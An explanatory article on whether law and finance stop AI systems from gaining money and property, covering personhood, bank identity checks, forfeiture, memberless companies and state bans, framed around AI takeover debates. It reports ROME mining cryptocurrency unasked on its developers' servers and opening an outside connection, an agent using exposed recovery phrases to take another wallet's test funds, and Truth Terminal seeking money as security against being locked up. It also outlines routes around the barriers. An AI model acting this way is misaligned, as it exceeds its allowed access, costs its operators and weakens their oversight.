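# Legal and financial barriers to AI systems accumulating money and property

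## The argument that an AI cannot get rich, and the rules behind it

Legal and financial barriers to AI wealth are the laws, identity checks and enforcement powers that make it hard for an AI system to own property or hold money in its own right. They come up in debates about AI safety because most accounts of an AI takeover involve things that cost money, such as computers, electricity, laboratories and human help. A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people who worry about it usually have in mind misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. One objection is that such a system could never gather resources on a large scale, because property law and banking deal only with human beings and the organisations they set up.

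AI agents now handle money, so the question is no longer hypothetical. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or placing orders, with little step-by-step human direction. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) opens with an event from the summer of 2024, when the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents that had access to their own wallets.

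### The four claims

Put as strongly as possible, the objection consists of four claims.

1. An AI cannot own anything, because only persons in the legal sense can own property and the law does not count AI systems among them.
2. An AI cannot open accounts, because banks and regulated exchanges must establish who their customer is, and an AI has no passport, birth certificate or tax number.
3. An AI cannot keep what it gets, because stolen or suspicious money sooner or later passes through firms that watch transactions, and those firms and the courts can freeze it and take it away.
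4. An AI cannot get enough, because even a record theft is tiny beside the world economy, and the governments and companies that would resist start out far richer.

The claims support each other. An AI that fooled a bank's identity check would still risk having its funds frozen, and one that avoided the freeze would still have little money compared with a government.

Hardly anyone has set out all four together. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the usual case for existential risk from AI, comes closest. Grace argues that people owe most of their power to their place in society, including their jobs, wages and legal rights, and rather little to individual intelligence. An AI without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. If humans own the AI, they also collect what its work earns, so it could do brilliant work for years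 without getting richer. Grace pictures a world in which AI systems have no "private fortunes", but acknowledges that the argument concerns systems around or somewhat above human ability, and that they might take power anyway in the long run. The argument also does not cover banks or seizures.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more bluntly that an AI cannot get enough resources. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, so a small edge in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI, the reviewer writes, would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but they needed the state's resources to build anything, and the politicians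 stayed in charge. The size of the world economy also supports the argument. It produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a theft of $1 billion would equal about one part in 100,000 of annual output. But these points concern only the AI's starting position. They do not show that the gap would stay as wide, or how much money a takeover would need.

The most emphatic statements that AI systems cannot open accounts come from people who want to sell or build a way around the problem. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) calls the identity requirements of banks and card networks "insurmountable for autonomous agents". Xu argues that setting up a company or a trust does not solve this, because a human director or beneficiary still has to stand behind it. Xu proposes using a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly and that anyone can use without showing identification.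 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, made the same point in March 2026, saying that AI agents cannot meet banks' identity requirements and that a cryptocurrency wallet has none (FinTech Weekly, 2026). He repeated it in a post that appears in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*. Coinbase had launched wallets for AI agents a month before Armstrong's March statement, so he was also promoting a product, but his point about banks' identity requirements is legally sound.

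Researchers with no product to sell agree that identity checks are an obstacle. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes *self-sovereign* agents, which would earn money, pay for their own computing and launch copies of themselves. To earn money and to copy themselves, they would have to spend cryptocurrency directly, because they have no natural person's identity to show a bank. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identity checks among the few areas where models of August 2025 still fell short of copying themselves and surviving without human help. That finding is dated, because models have improved a great deal since then, and it concerned what models could do rather than what the law permits.

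Marino and Juels, who are warning about AI and cryptocurrency, give the best description of the mechanism behind the claim that an AI cannot keep its gains. Ordinary money generally has to be held in banks, so governments can have banks watch, halt or freeze transactions. Marino and Juels go too far when they write that nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment on a blockchain. The large issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, can freeze coins and have done so many times. Marino and Juels also grant that authorities can exert control at the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A defender of the argument can therefore extend it to cryptocurrency, because coins are of little use to an AI until somebody accepts them for servers or labour, and many of those sellers answer to regulators.

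### What legal personhood is

Legal personhood is the recognised ability to hold rights and duties in law. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) lists owning property, suing and opening a bank account among the rights, and paying tax, keeping contracts and answering for negligence among the duties. Nearly every legal system has two kinds of person. Human beings are natural persons, while companies and other bodies that the law treats as a single holder of rights are juridical or juristic persons.

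The second category is old. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) gives its traditional starting point as a commentary of 1250, in which Pope Innocent IV described monasteries as fictional persons with certain rights but no soul. Brakel cites the Dutch East India Company, which in 1602 became the first modern company able to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies have what Brakel calls "thin" personhood, which includes these three rights but no vote, and would be enough for an AI to get rich.

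An AI would not need to be conscious to have legal standing. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations, trusts and states are not conscious, and that the law gives them standing because it is a convenient way to bundle assets and assign liability. The barrier is therefore a choice that legislators could change. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds little doubt that a state could give AI systems some form of personality, and expects that other states would then probably recognise it. For now, American state legislatures are mostly moving the other way. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among the states with bans on AI personhood listed in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

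Lawmakers have practical reasons to hesitate before granting AI systems legal personhood. A court must be able to find and punish a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the case of a language model that runs in many copies at once, where it is unclear which copy would be the person and whose debts would survive if somebody merged two of them. Claudio Zucca, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), worries about limited liability, the rule that a company's creditors cannot pursue its owners. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread a risky business over many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it caused. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI would work as a fine, and considers the current refusal to grant AI personhood a restraint worth keeping.

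### Owning, controlling and benefiting

Ownership is a legal right that courts will defend. Control is the practical power to decide what happens to an asset, and benefit is the use of the asset or the proceeds from it. The same person usually has all three, so everyday speech doesn't distinguish them. A pension fund manager, however, controls billions that belong to other people, and a car thief controls and benefits from a car without owning it. A nominee is a person named as owner, director or account holder on behalf of someone else, who gives the orders.

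Investigators care mainly about the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network gives the example of a shoe seller. The seller can trade in their own name or set up a company and be registered as its owner. If a second company owns the first, the register shows only that company, and investigators have to find out who owns it. More layers or forged identities make the seller harder to find, but there is still a human who takes the profit. Knobel's last case has no such human. An AI agent told to design the most appealing shoe decides to test its design by selling it, forms a company under a false name and opens an account to receive the money. A search for the beneficial owner would then find nobody, or perhaps a user who had asked only for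 a design.

The claim that an AI cannot own anything concerns only ownership, and an AI can control or benefit from assets it does not own. An AI that trades with a firm's money controls that money, although the firm owns it and the shareholders benefit. An AI that has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the coins whether or not a court would recognise its title to them. "Benefit" is a less natural word for a machine, but an AI benefits in the same way when money pays for the servers it runs on or for whatever it is trying to achieve. Without ownership, an AI lacks legal protection, because it cannot go to court when somebody takes the asset away or make a contract that binds the other side. That is a real handicap for anyone building a business over decades, but much less of one for a thief. The argument that an AI cannot get rich therefore depends more on the other claims,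 about accounts, seizure and scale.

### From opening an account to losing the money

A newly registered company might apply for an account at an American bank. A few months later, $3 million arrives in the account and leaves within two days.

A bank must first identify the applicant through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It collects at least a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and compares them with a passport or outside databases. Many banks do this remotely, using a photograph of the document and a short video of the applicant's face. If the applicant is a company, the bank asks for registration papers and details of the human who signs for it. It also checks the names against sanctions lists. An AI that applied honestly, as itself, would fail at this stage because it could not provide the required identity details.

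Then the bank looks for the beneficial owner. Under the American rule, it records every human who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one human who runs it, such as the chief executive. It needs the manager's name even if nobody owns that much. International standards contain a similar fallback. A company account therefore has at least one human name on file, though the bank may learn little from it about who, or what, makes the decisions.

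Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. The bank knows roughly what the company does and how much money it expected to move, and software checks whether each payment fits. The software also looks for patterns typical of money laundering, such as funds that leave as soon as they arrive. The $3 million would probably set off an alert, and an analyst would ask the company for invoices. The bank reports cash transactions above $10,000 to the government whether or not they look suspicious, and it is a crime to split up a sum to stay under that limit.

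If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. Banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days of noticing them, and may not tell the customer. The report does not stop the payment. In Britain, a bank that wants protection from prosecution asks the National Crime Agency for consent before moving the money, and the agency has seven working days to refuse. The American system has no general pause like this, so money that is moved quickly can be abroad before an investigator reads the report.

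Freezing an asset stops it from moving but leaves its ownership unchanged. A bank can restrict an account under its own terms, a court can order a freeze, and sanctions law requires banks to immediately block the property of anyone on a sanctions list. Forfeiture transfers ownership to the state. It takes longer than freezing, and American prosecutors have two main ways to pursue it. Criminal forfeiture follows a defendant's conviction. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property itself, which is why cases have names like *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*. In a civil case, the government must show that the property more likely than not has the required connection to a crime. Anyone who wants the property back must come forward and state their interest in it under penalty of perjury.

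Civil forfeiture is probably the best support for the claim that an AI cannot keep what it gets. The asset is the defendant, so the state does not have to put the AI on trial or even establish that an AI was involved. An AI could not file a claim, since it is not a person in law, and a human who filed one for it would have to explain where the money came from. Knobel points out in ACAMS Today that criminals fear prison but an AI agent may be indifferent to any penalty, so enforcement would have to work through the money alone. A court order moves money only if a bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer carries it out. Under self-custody, the holder of a cryptocurrency keeps its secret key and no firm stands in between, so the state needs the key to take the money.

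### The rules in late 2026

Together these duties make up anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The common template comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 Recommendations, which are not law. The Task Force assesses how well each country or territory complies, and those on its public list of weak performers face slower and more expensive dealings with foreign banks. It extended the standards to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019. In June 2025 it tightened the requirements on which sender and recipient details must accompany a payment, and countries have until the end of 2030 to comply.

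The foundation of the US rules is still the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress added the customer identification duty after the September 2001 attacks, and the rule on companies' beneficial owners has applied to banks since 2018. The newest addition is the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which brings issuers of dollar stablecoins under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

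The European Union adopted Regulation 2024/1624 to replace differing national laws with a single set of rules. The regulation entered into force in July 2024 but does not apply until 10 July 2027, so in late 2026 European banks still follow national laws based on older directives. It will ban cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts and cap cash payments to businesses at €10,000. Guidelines on identifying customers remotely are also due by 2027. These are directly relevant to AI because Knobel expects that an AI agent seeking an account would apply online with a generated passport image.

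All these rules assume a human customer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, raises the question of who the customer is when an AI agent controls an account or wallet and transacts by itself. For a bank account, a workable answer is the human or company whose name is on it. A self-custody wallet may have no customer, because no institution is involved. *SoK* adds that agents moving money at scale could amount to unregistered money services businesses, and that no jurisdiction licenses an AI agent as a financial institution.

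Some writers want to close the gap with checks on the AI itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" controls, under which a firm would establish which legal person stands behind an AI agent, what the agent can do and how much it may spend. The firm would also keep evidence linking each action to an instruction, and know who can revoke the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would go further and make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Each business that refused to deal with unregistered agents would reduce the resources available to an AI that had escaped and was copying itself. The proposal would not stop such an AI from breaking into computers, and it would work best if registration came before agents were in wide use, which is no longer possible.

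### The four replies

Critics of the argument have four main replies. First, people can hold property for an AI. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines human allies who rent servers and acquire buildings that would officially belong to them. Second, an AI can do without banks and hold cryptocurrency, because a blockchain address requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, as Marino and Juels note. Third, it can earn money lawfully, through freelance work or trading, which would give nobody grounds to seize the money. Fourth, it may never need its own money, because humans will have put AI systems in charge of so many companies, machines and weapons. Cold Takes presents this as the default course of events.

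## Truth Terminal and ROME: two AI systems and cryptocurrency

In 2024, strangers sent a chatbot called Truth Terminal enough cryptocurrency to make it a millionaire, at least on paper. The case combines the first two replies to the argument, because the money was in cryptocurrency and a human, the bot's creator Andy Ayrey, held it for the AI. Helm, a reporter for The Information, describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. ROME, a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, received no gifts but began to mine cryptocurrency on the team's own processors during its training, although no one had asked it to.

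### How Truth Terminal came by its money

In early 2024 Ayrey set up two copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, to talk to each other endlessly. Dodge's *Slop World*, an issue of the newsletter Pirate Wires, reports about 9,000 conversations. One of them produced a mock religion around "goatse", a crude shock image from the early internet. Ayrey then tried to train a model to imitate himself, using Llama, which Meta lets anyone download and modify. He mistakenly filled the training data with things he had said that Claude refused to go along with. The resulting model had a foul-mouthed, attention-seeking persona and kept returning to the mock religion. In mid-2024 he gave it an account on X.

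Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among Truth Terminal's first few dozen followers. The two negotiated in public. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs quotes the bot asking for $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 as "financial security" in case it got locked up or could no longer make money. In July 2024, Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant.

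The larger sums came from memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies named after internet jokes, usually with no business behind them. Anyone can create one on a website such as pump.fun. The bot had been posting about something it called "Goatseus Maximus", and in October 2024 an anonymous user created a coin of that name (GOAT). According to Squiffs, buyers coaxed the bot into endorsing the coin, and its market value rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) puts the value above $500 million little more than a week after launch, and Dodge gives a figure of $1.3 billion.

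Only a small part of this belonged to Truth Terminal. Another X user had prompted the bot to set up a wallet, and people sent coins to it, many of them hoping that a mention from the bot would push up the price. Arkham, a blockchain data company, used the phrase "The First AI Millionaire" in the headline of *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), when the wallet held about $656,000, nearly all of it in 1.93 million GOAT. The total passed a million dollars soon afterwards. DEXTools' *What Is Fartcoin?* (2026) explains that somebody else created a second coin, Fartcoin, after reading the bot's posts. Its market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. By then the bot's wallets contained more than 500 kinds of coin. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* valued them at $43 million. That figure seems to leave out a large block of Fartcoin that Ayrey had just sold,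 so the peak was probably higher.

### Who held the keys

In an October 2024 post on X, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity. He said he would leave the coins alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions. Truth Terminal could write about money but, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, it could not trade.

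Brian Armstrong of Coinbase publicly asked Truth Terminal whether its human creator fully controlled its wallet, and offered it one of its own. IQ.wiki records that the bot had earlier posted "I have no personal autonomy because I have no wallet", which looks like a request for one. But it replied to Armstrong by asking what species Russell was, apparently referring to Armstrong's dog. In response, traders bid up the price of a coin named Russell.

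The posts were also less independent than the bot's reputation suggests. Ayrey maintained that Truth Terminal wrote all of them, and the model did generate the words. But a language model can continue a text in many ways, and Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he selects among the branches and steers towards the novel ones. He told Pirate Wires that he does not let the bot post some things. He also built a filter to reduce its dealings with the cryptocurrency enthusiasts who were besieging it. One of them had got it to post about a coin by threatening to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. An AI that gives in to such threats would probably have soon lost its money if it had held the keys. Human custody was risky too, since a hacker in Australia hacked Ayrey, defrauded people and gambled away the takings in online casinos.

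A chatbot cannot own property, so the gifts had to legally belong to someone else. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia and not a strong source on legal matters, existing laws treated them as Ayrey's personal property. This is consistent with Vasileva's account that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the coins to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. The gap in the law therefore did not stop an AI project from accumulating assets, but it made Ayrey the owner of coins he had not asked for and could not easily sell.

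In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation, the Truth Collective, to manage the wallets and the intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), the foundation could hire a team, make grants and buy processors, and Ayrey saw it as a stopgap until Truth Terminal could become an autonomous entity. For now it enters into contracts through human custodians. The bot gets some of the benefit of the money, since the foundation exists to support it, but neither owns nor controls it. If the custodians decided to spend everything on something else, Truth Terminal could object on X but could not stop them. It might not object, because Dodge reports that it has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

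### What the coins were really worth

The $43 million figure was the number of coins multiplied by their latest prices. Over $25 million of it came from 90,000 units of a single coin, BORI. Vasileva warns that Truth Terminal could not easily sell the donated coins without killing the projects behind them.

The reason is that holders of many memecoins sell to a pool rather than to buyers with standing offers. A pool is a program that holds some of the coin and some of another currency, and sets the price from the ratio between the two. In the most common design, the product of the two quantities must stay constant. Suppose a pool contains 1 million coins and $1 million, so the price is $1, and an AI's wallet holds another 10 million coins, worth $10 million on paper. If the wallet's holder sells them all, the pool ends up with 11 million coins and, to keep the product constant, about $91,000.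 The seller receives roughly $909,000, and the price drops below one cent.

Even the latest price may be a poor guide to what a memecoin holding is worth. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes low liquidity and extreme volatility as typical of memecoins. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price and found that ownership of 385 was concentrated in a few wallets. The ten largest holders of each of those 385 coins controlled 78 percent of its supply on average. A few insiders can push up the price of such a coin by trading among themselves, which makes anyone who received it as a gift look richer, but the gain can vanish just as fast.

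Fartcoin was easier to sell than most coins. On 21 January 2025 Ayrey and a finance committee sold 15 million Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer in a private deal. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that the buyer had to hold them "responsibly". Two days later Fartcoin traded at $1.45, which would make the block worth about $22 million. Buyers normally want a discount for taking on such a volatile coin and promising not to dump it, but even half the quoted price would have brought in about $11 million. Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, a similar asset, which Ayrey planned to keep for the long term.

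The value of Truth Terminal's collection in late 2026 is uncertain, but it is probably a small fraction of the peak. Roberts (2026), in a January Fortune newsletter, lists well-known memecoins that had lost 91 to 99 percent of their value. If Truth Terminal's collection fell as far, the $43 million would have shrunk to between $0.4 million and $4 million.

The newsletter amistrongeryet described the affair as more about cryptocurrency than about AI, which is largely right. Truth Terminal got rich because it was a novelty in a speculative boom and speculators used it as advertising, not because it traded well or sold anything useful. Still, an investor gave it $50,000 after it asked for money, and hundreds of gifts followed, although no court would have recognised the bot as their owner. Identity checks were no obstacle because Ayrey could act as the customer whenever a bank or an exchange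 required one. He was neither hired nor deceived, unlike the human fronts people usually imagine for an AI.

### ROME's unrequested mining

ROME works on programming tasks by running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and responding to the results. Its developers trained it partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report, briefly describes what went wrong.

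Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed at first that someone had configured the servers badly or that an intruder had got in, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the timing of the alerts with its own records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and executing code. The logs showed that the model had initiated those steps itself, although they were neither requested in its task instructions nor needed to complete the tasks.

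In mining, a computer performs calculations that help to run a cryptocurrency network, and the network pays for them in new coins. The payment goes to a blockchain address, which requires no identification. Mining turns computing power into money without a bank, employer or customer, so it may be the most direct way for an AI that already runs on expensive processors to earn an income. Whoever pays for the processors bears the cost, and *Let It Flow* lists higher operating costs along with legal and reputational risk.

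The report doesn't give the amount mined. It is unclear how long the mining lasted, whether it ever produced a coin, and who could have spent one. The sum was probably small, because mining on graphics processors, the kind used to train AI, has paid poorly since September 2022, when Ethereum, the largest network that rewarded it, stopped using mining.

The motive is just as unclear. *Let It Flow* calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. An instrumental action serves some further goal, and people who worry about AI takeover expect capable systems to seek money because it helps with almost any goal. But the developers also say that the mining did nothing for the tasks ROME was given, and they do not identify another goal that it served. ROME may simply have reproduced something from its training data, which included a lot of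 code and many records of people working at a command line, without any plan for the proceeds. The incident is good evidence that a model can start to acquire resources without being told to, but only weak evidence that ROME wanted them.

ROME mined cryptocurrency on the developers' own machines, and nothing in their account suggests that it copied itself to other computers. In one case, however, it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which the developers thought could weaken their supervision of it. They later reviewed the logs of the entire dataset, sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories and built training material to discourage it.

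A firewall of the kind that companies use against human intruders caught ROME, and the staff still needed several runs to work out that their own model was responsible. No bank or regulator helped stop it. Truth Terminal had far more money but could not spend any of it without Ayrey. In both cases, people controlled something the AI depended on: the wallet's key for Truth Terminal and the training servers for ROME. An AI with its own key, running on computers that nobody monitored, would have faced neither barrier.

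*OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) describes a more recent incident in which an AI agent did get hold of a key. The agent, an OpenAI research model, had run out of money for its transactions. It found recovery phrases publicly exposed online and used them to access another wallet's funds. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which anyone can reconstruct a wallet's secret key. Nobody lost real money, because Sepolia is a practice version of Ethereum whose coins have no market value. These phrases would work the same way on the real network, since the software checks only that the key is correct.

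## Whether an AI can own property through a company without members

An AI that has the key to a wallet controls the coins but has no legal title to them. A company could hold the title, because companies can own property. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form, are called members, and an LLC may be able to carry on under the direction of software after losing all of them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first suggested this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He argued that Bitcoin already allowed software to do business for itself without a bank, and that a company without members would be a useful legal structure for it.

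### How the memberless company works

The founder proceeds as follows.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money, other assets and usually the program itself to the company.
4. The person withdraws and names no successor.

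If this works, the company keeps its property and nobody has the right to overrule the program. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern writes that software could make contracts, own property, sue and be sued this way. Legally, the company does these things and the AI only controls the company, but the practical difference is small when no human shares that control.

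Ordinary contracts often depend on an outside fact, such as a loan whose interest rate follows a published index. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) extends this idea to software, arguing that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. For example, the agreement might require the company to sell its warehouse whenever the program outputs an instruction to sell. A judge deciding whether the sale was valid could read the agreement and check the output, without asking whether a program can be a legal person.

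The fourth step depends on the wording of the statutes. About twenty states have based their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model text. Under the model, an LLC is "an entity distinct from its members" and has "perpetual duration". However, under section 701, one event that dissolves a company is "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

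However, much of the model act consists of default rules, which apply only if the operating agreement does not replace them. Section 110 lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, which include a court's power to dissolve a company in certain circumstances but not the 90-day rule. On Bayern's reading, a founder can therefore write an agreement under which the company continues indefinitely without members.

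Under section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC law, an LLC dissolves when it has no members unless a new one joins within 90 days "or such other period as is provided for in the limited liability company agreement". A founder could try to keep an LLC going without members by setting a period of a thousand years. New York has a similar clause with a default of 180 days.

In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues looked for equivalents in German, Swiss and British law. Other countries are often stricter. A British company, for example, must have at least one human director. A British limited liability partnership, however, has no directors, and its members can be companies.

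### Where the argument could fail

No court appears to have upheld a permanently memberless company, and a judge would have reasons to doubt one. The model act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members, so it is debatable whether the agreement still exists once the members are gone. Bayern can reply that the act also makes the agreement binding on the company itself. But a judge might conclude that the 90 days exist to give heirs time to find a new owner, and that waiting a thousand years for one is an evasion. The founder could try to avoid the dissolution rule by forming two companies and making each the only member of the other. Neither would then be memberless, but a hostile judge might reject this arrangement too.

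In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern considers how courts are likely to respond. His critics expect judges to find some way to block the device, because it is too far from their experience, because they fear that robots will take over the world, or because the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects these objections. Delaware's LLC statute gives him some support, since it directs courts to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

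The decided cases point the other way, but none of them required disregarding a company that a state had already registered. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes, and the tribunal refused to treat it as one. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality to new kinds of entity. A memberless company could probably trade for years without anyone questioning its status, since suppliers care mostly about getting paid. It would be much more likely to lose that status if a creditor or a state attorney general challenged it.

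A human also has to start the process. The forum post *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* says that most if not all states require a natural person to file the papers for every company. But the model act lets "one or more persons" form an LLC, and its definition of a person includes companies. A memberless company might therefore be able to form others without a new human founder, which matters if AI-run companies start to multiply.

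Practical requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the dissolution rule. An LLC needs a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers, and it has to pay its fees on time or the state can dissolve it. To get a federal tax number, it must name a human "responsible party" who has their own tax number. Banks also ask for the name of a human who runs the company. A memberless company could own a warehouse or bitcoin, but it could not truthfully name such a person, so it would have to use a nominee or lie to open a bank account.

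### Algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the problem is much wider than Bayern's device. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) defines algorithmic entities as legal entities with no human controllers, which can include a company whose human owner never intervenes. In the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, LoPucki (2018) described a consensus among scholars that anyone may legally put an algorithm in control of a corporation. Most of the objections to the memberless company don't apply to this arrangement, because a compliant human remains on the register as the sole member. The 90-day period therefore never begins, and the program still makes the decisions.

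LoPucki expects these entities to do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, where having no human to arrest gives them the greatest advantage over competitors. A company also gives an algorithm an identity under which it can sign a lease or hire a contractor, and the landlord or contractor has no reason to suspect that no human is in charge.

Bayern's argument now rests mainly on LoPucki's explanation of why governments could not easily stop algorithms from controlling companies. Algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. States that register companies, particularly American ones, usually do not know who controls them, so they cannot tell which ones software controls. A company can also move its legal home quickly, and jurisdictions compete for registrations because they bring in fees and taxes. If Delaware banned algorithmic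 control, companies that wanted it could move to a place that allowed it and still do business in Delaware. LoPucki concludes that it is virtually impossible for any single government to regulate the practice.

Some competition of this kind took place in 2026. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation", and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes him as saying, "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required." Delaware is considering a company that an AI agent would manage. The Marshall Islands already registers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that use programs on a blockchain to hold funds and carry out decisions. Wyoming has done so since 2021, but the Institute for Autonomous Companies points out in *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* that the state's law was written for human members who vote, and that somebody still signs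 the formation papers.

The Argentine bill was less radical than Milei's description of it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter (the person who sets up the company) with unlimited liability. LoPucki may therefore have overestimated how far jurisdictions would go. Even a jurisdiction that wants fees has a reason to keep somebody accountable, because a company is worth little if foreign banks and customers refuse to deal with it.

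In *Science* in October 2023, Daniel Gervais and John Nay accepted that entities without human direction might soon enter the legal system, but argued that the law was readier for them than many people believed. Putting an AI inside a company would give people it injured a company to sue. They preferred this to a ban on developing powerful AI, and proposed research on building legal rules into AI agents and on training other AI systems to check that the agents comply.

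Their argument works best for an AI whose company has valuable assets within a court's reach, because such a company would generally do better to pay a judgment than to fight it. The argument works poorly for the businesses that worry LoPucki, because a criminal enterprise would keep its money where the court couldn't reach it.

### State bans on AI personhood

At least four American states had laws against AI personhood by late 2026. The Regulatory Review dates the first three to 2022, 2023 and 2024. It listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) had reported in mid-April that Tennessee had acted. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also counts Tennessee's law among the four passed.

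| State | Date | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The legal term "person" does not include "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" |
| Utah | 2024 | Government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, and the same goes for land, water, plants and animals |
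| Tennessee | 2026 | The definition of a person leaves out AI, along with algorithms, software and machines |

The laws mention rivers and animals as well as AI. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators were at first reacting mainly to the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and other natural objects as persons. Many of the bills share nearly identical text. Liebman (2026), who runs an animal law programme at the University of San Francisco, calls the laws "nonpersonhood statutes". The bills have focused on AI in particular only since 2025, and preventing an AI from getting rich was not among the main motives.

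None of the four laws would clearly stop an AI from owning property through a company. Idaho law bars granting personhood to an AI, but an AI would not need personhood to buy land there through a memberless LLC. The buyer would be the LLC, which the state treats as a person like any other company. North Dakota's definition of a person excludes AI but includes organisations. Utah's ban on recognising personhood is broader. A lawyer could argue that a court recognises an AI as a person if it enforces an agreement that gives the AI complete control, but a judge could just as easily reply that the court is recognising only the company. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the state bans, because the entity would be an ordinary company run by software.

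The company could also be formed in another state. American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. A company from a permissive state could register to do business in Idaho, and an Idaho judge would use its home state's law to determine who may run it.

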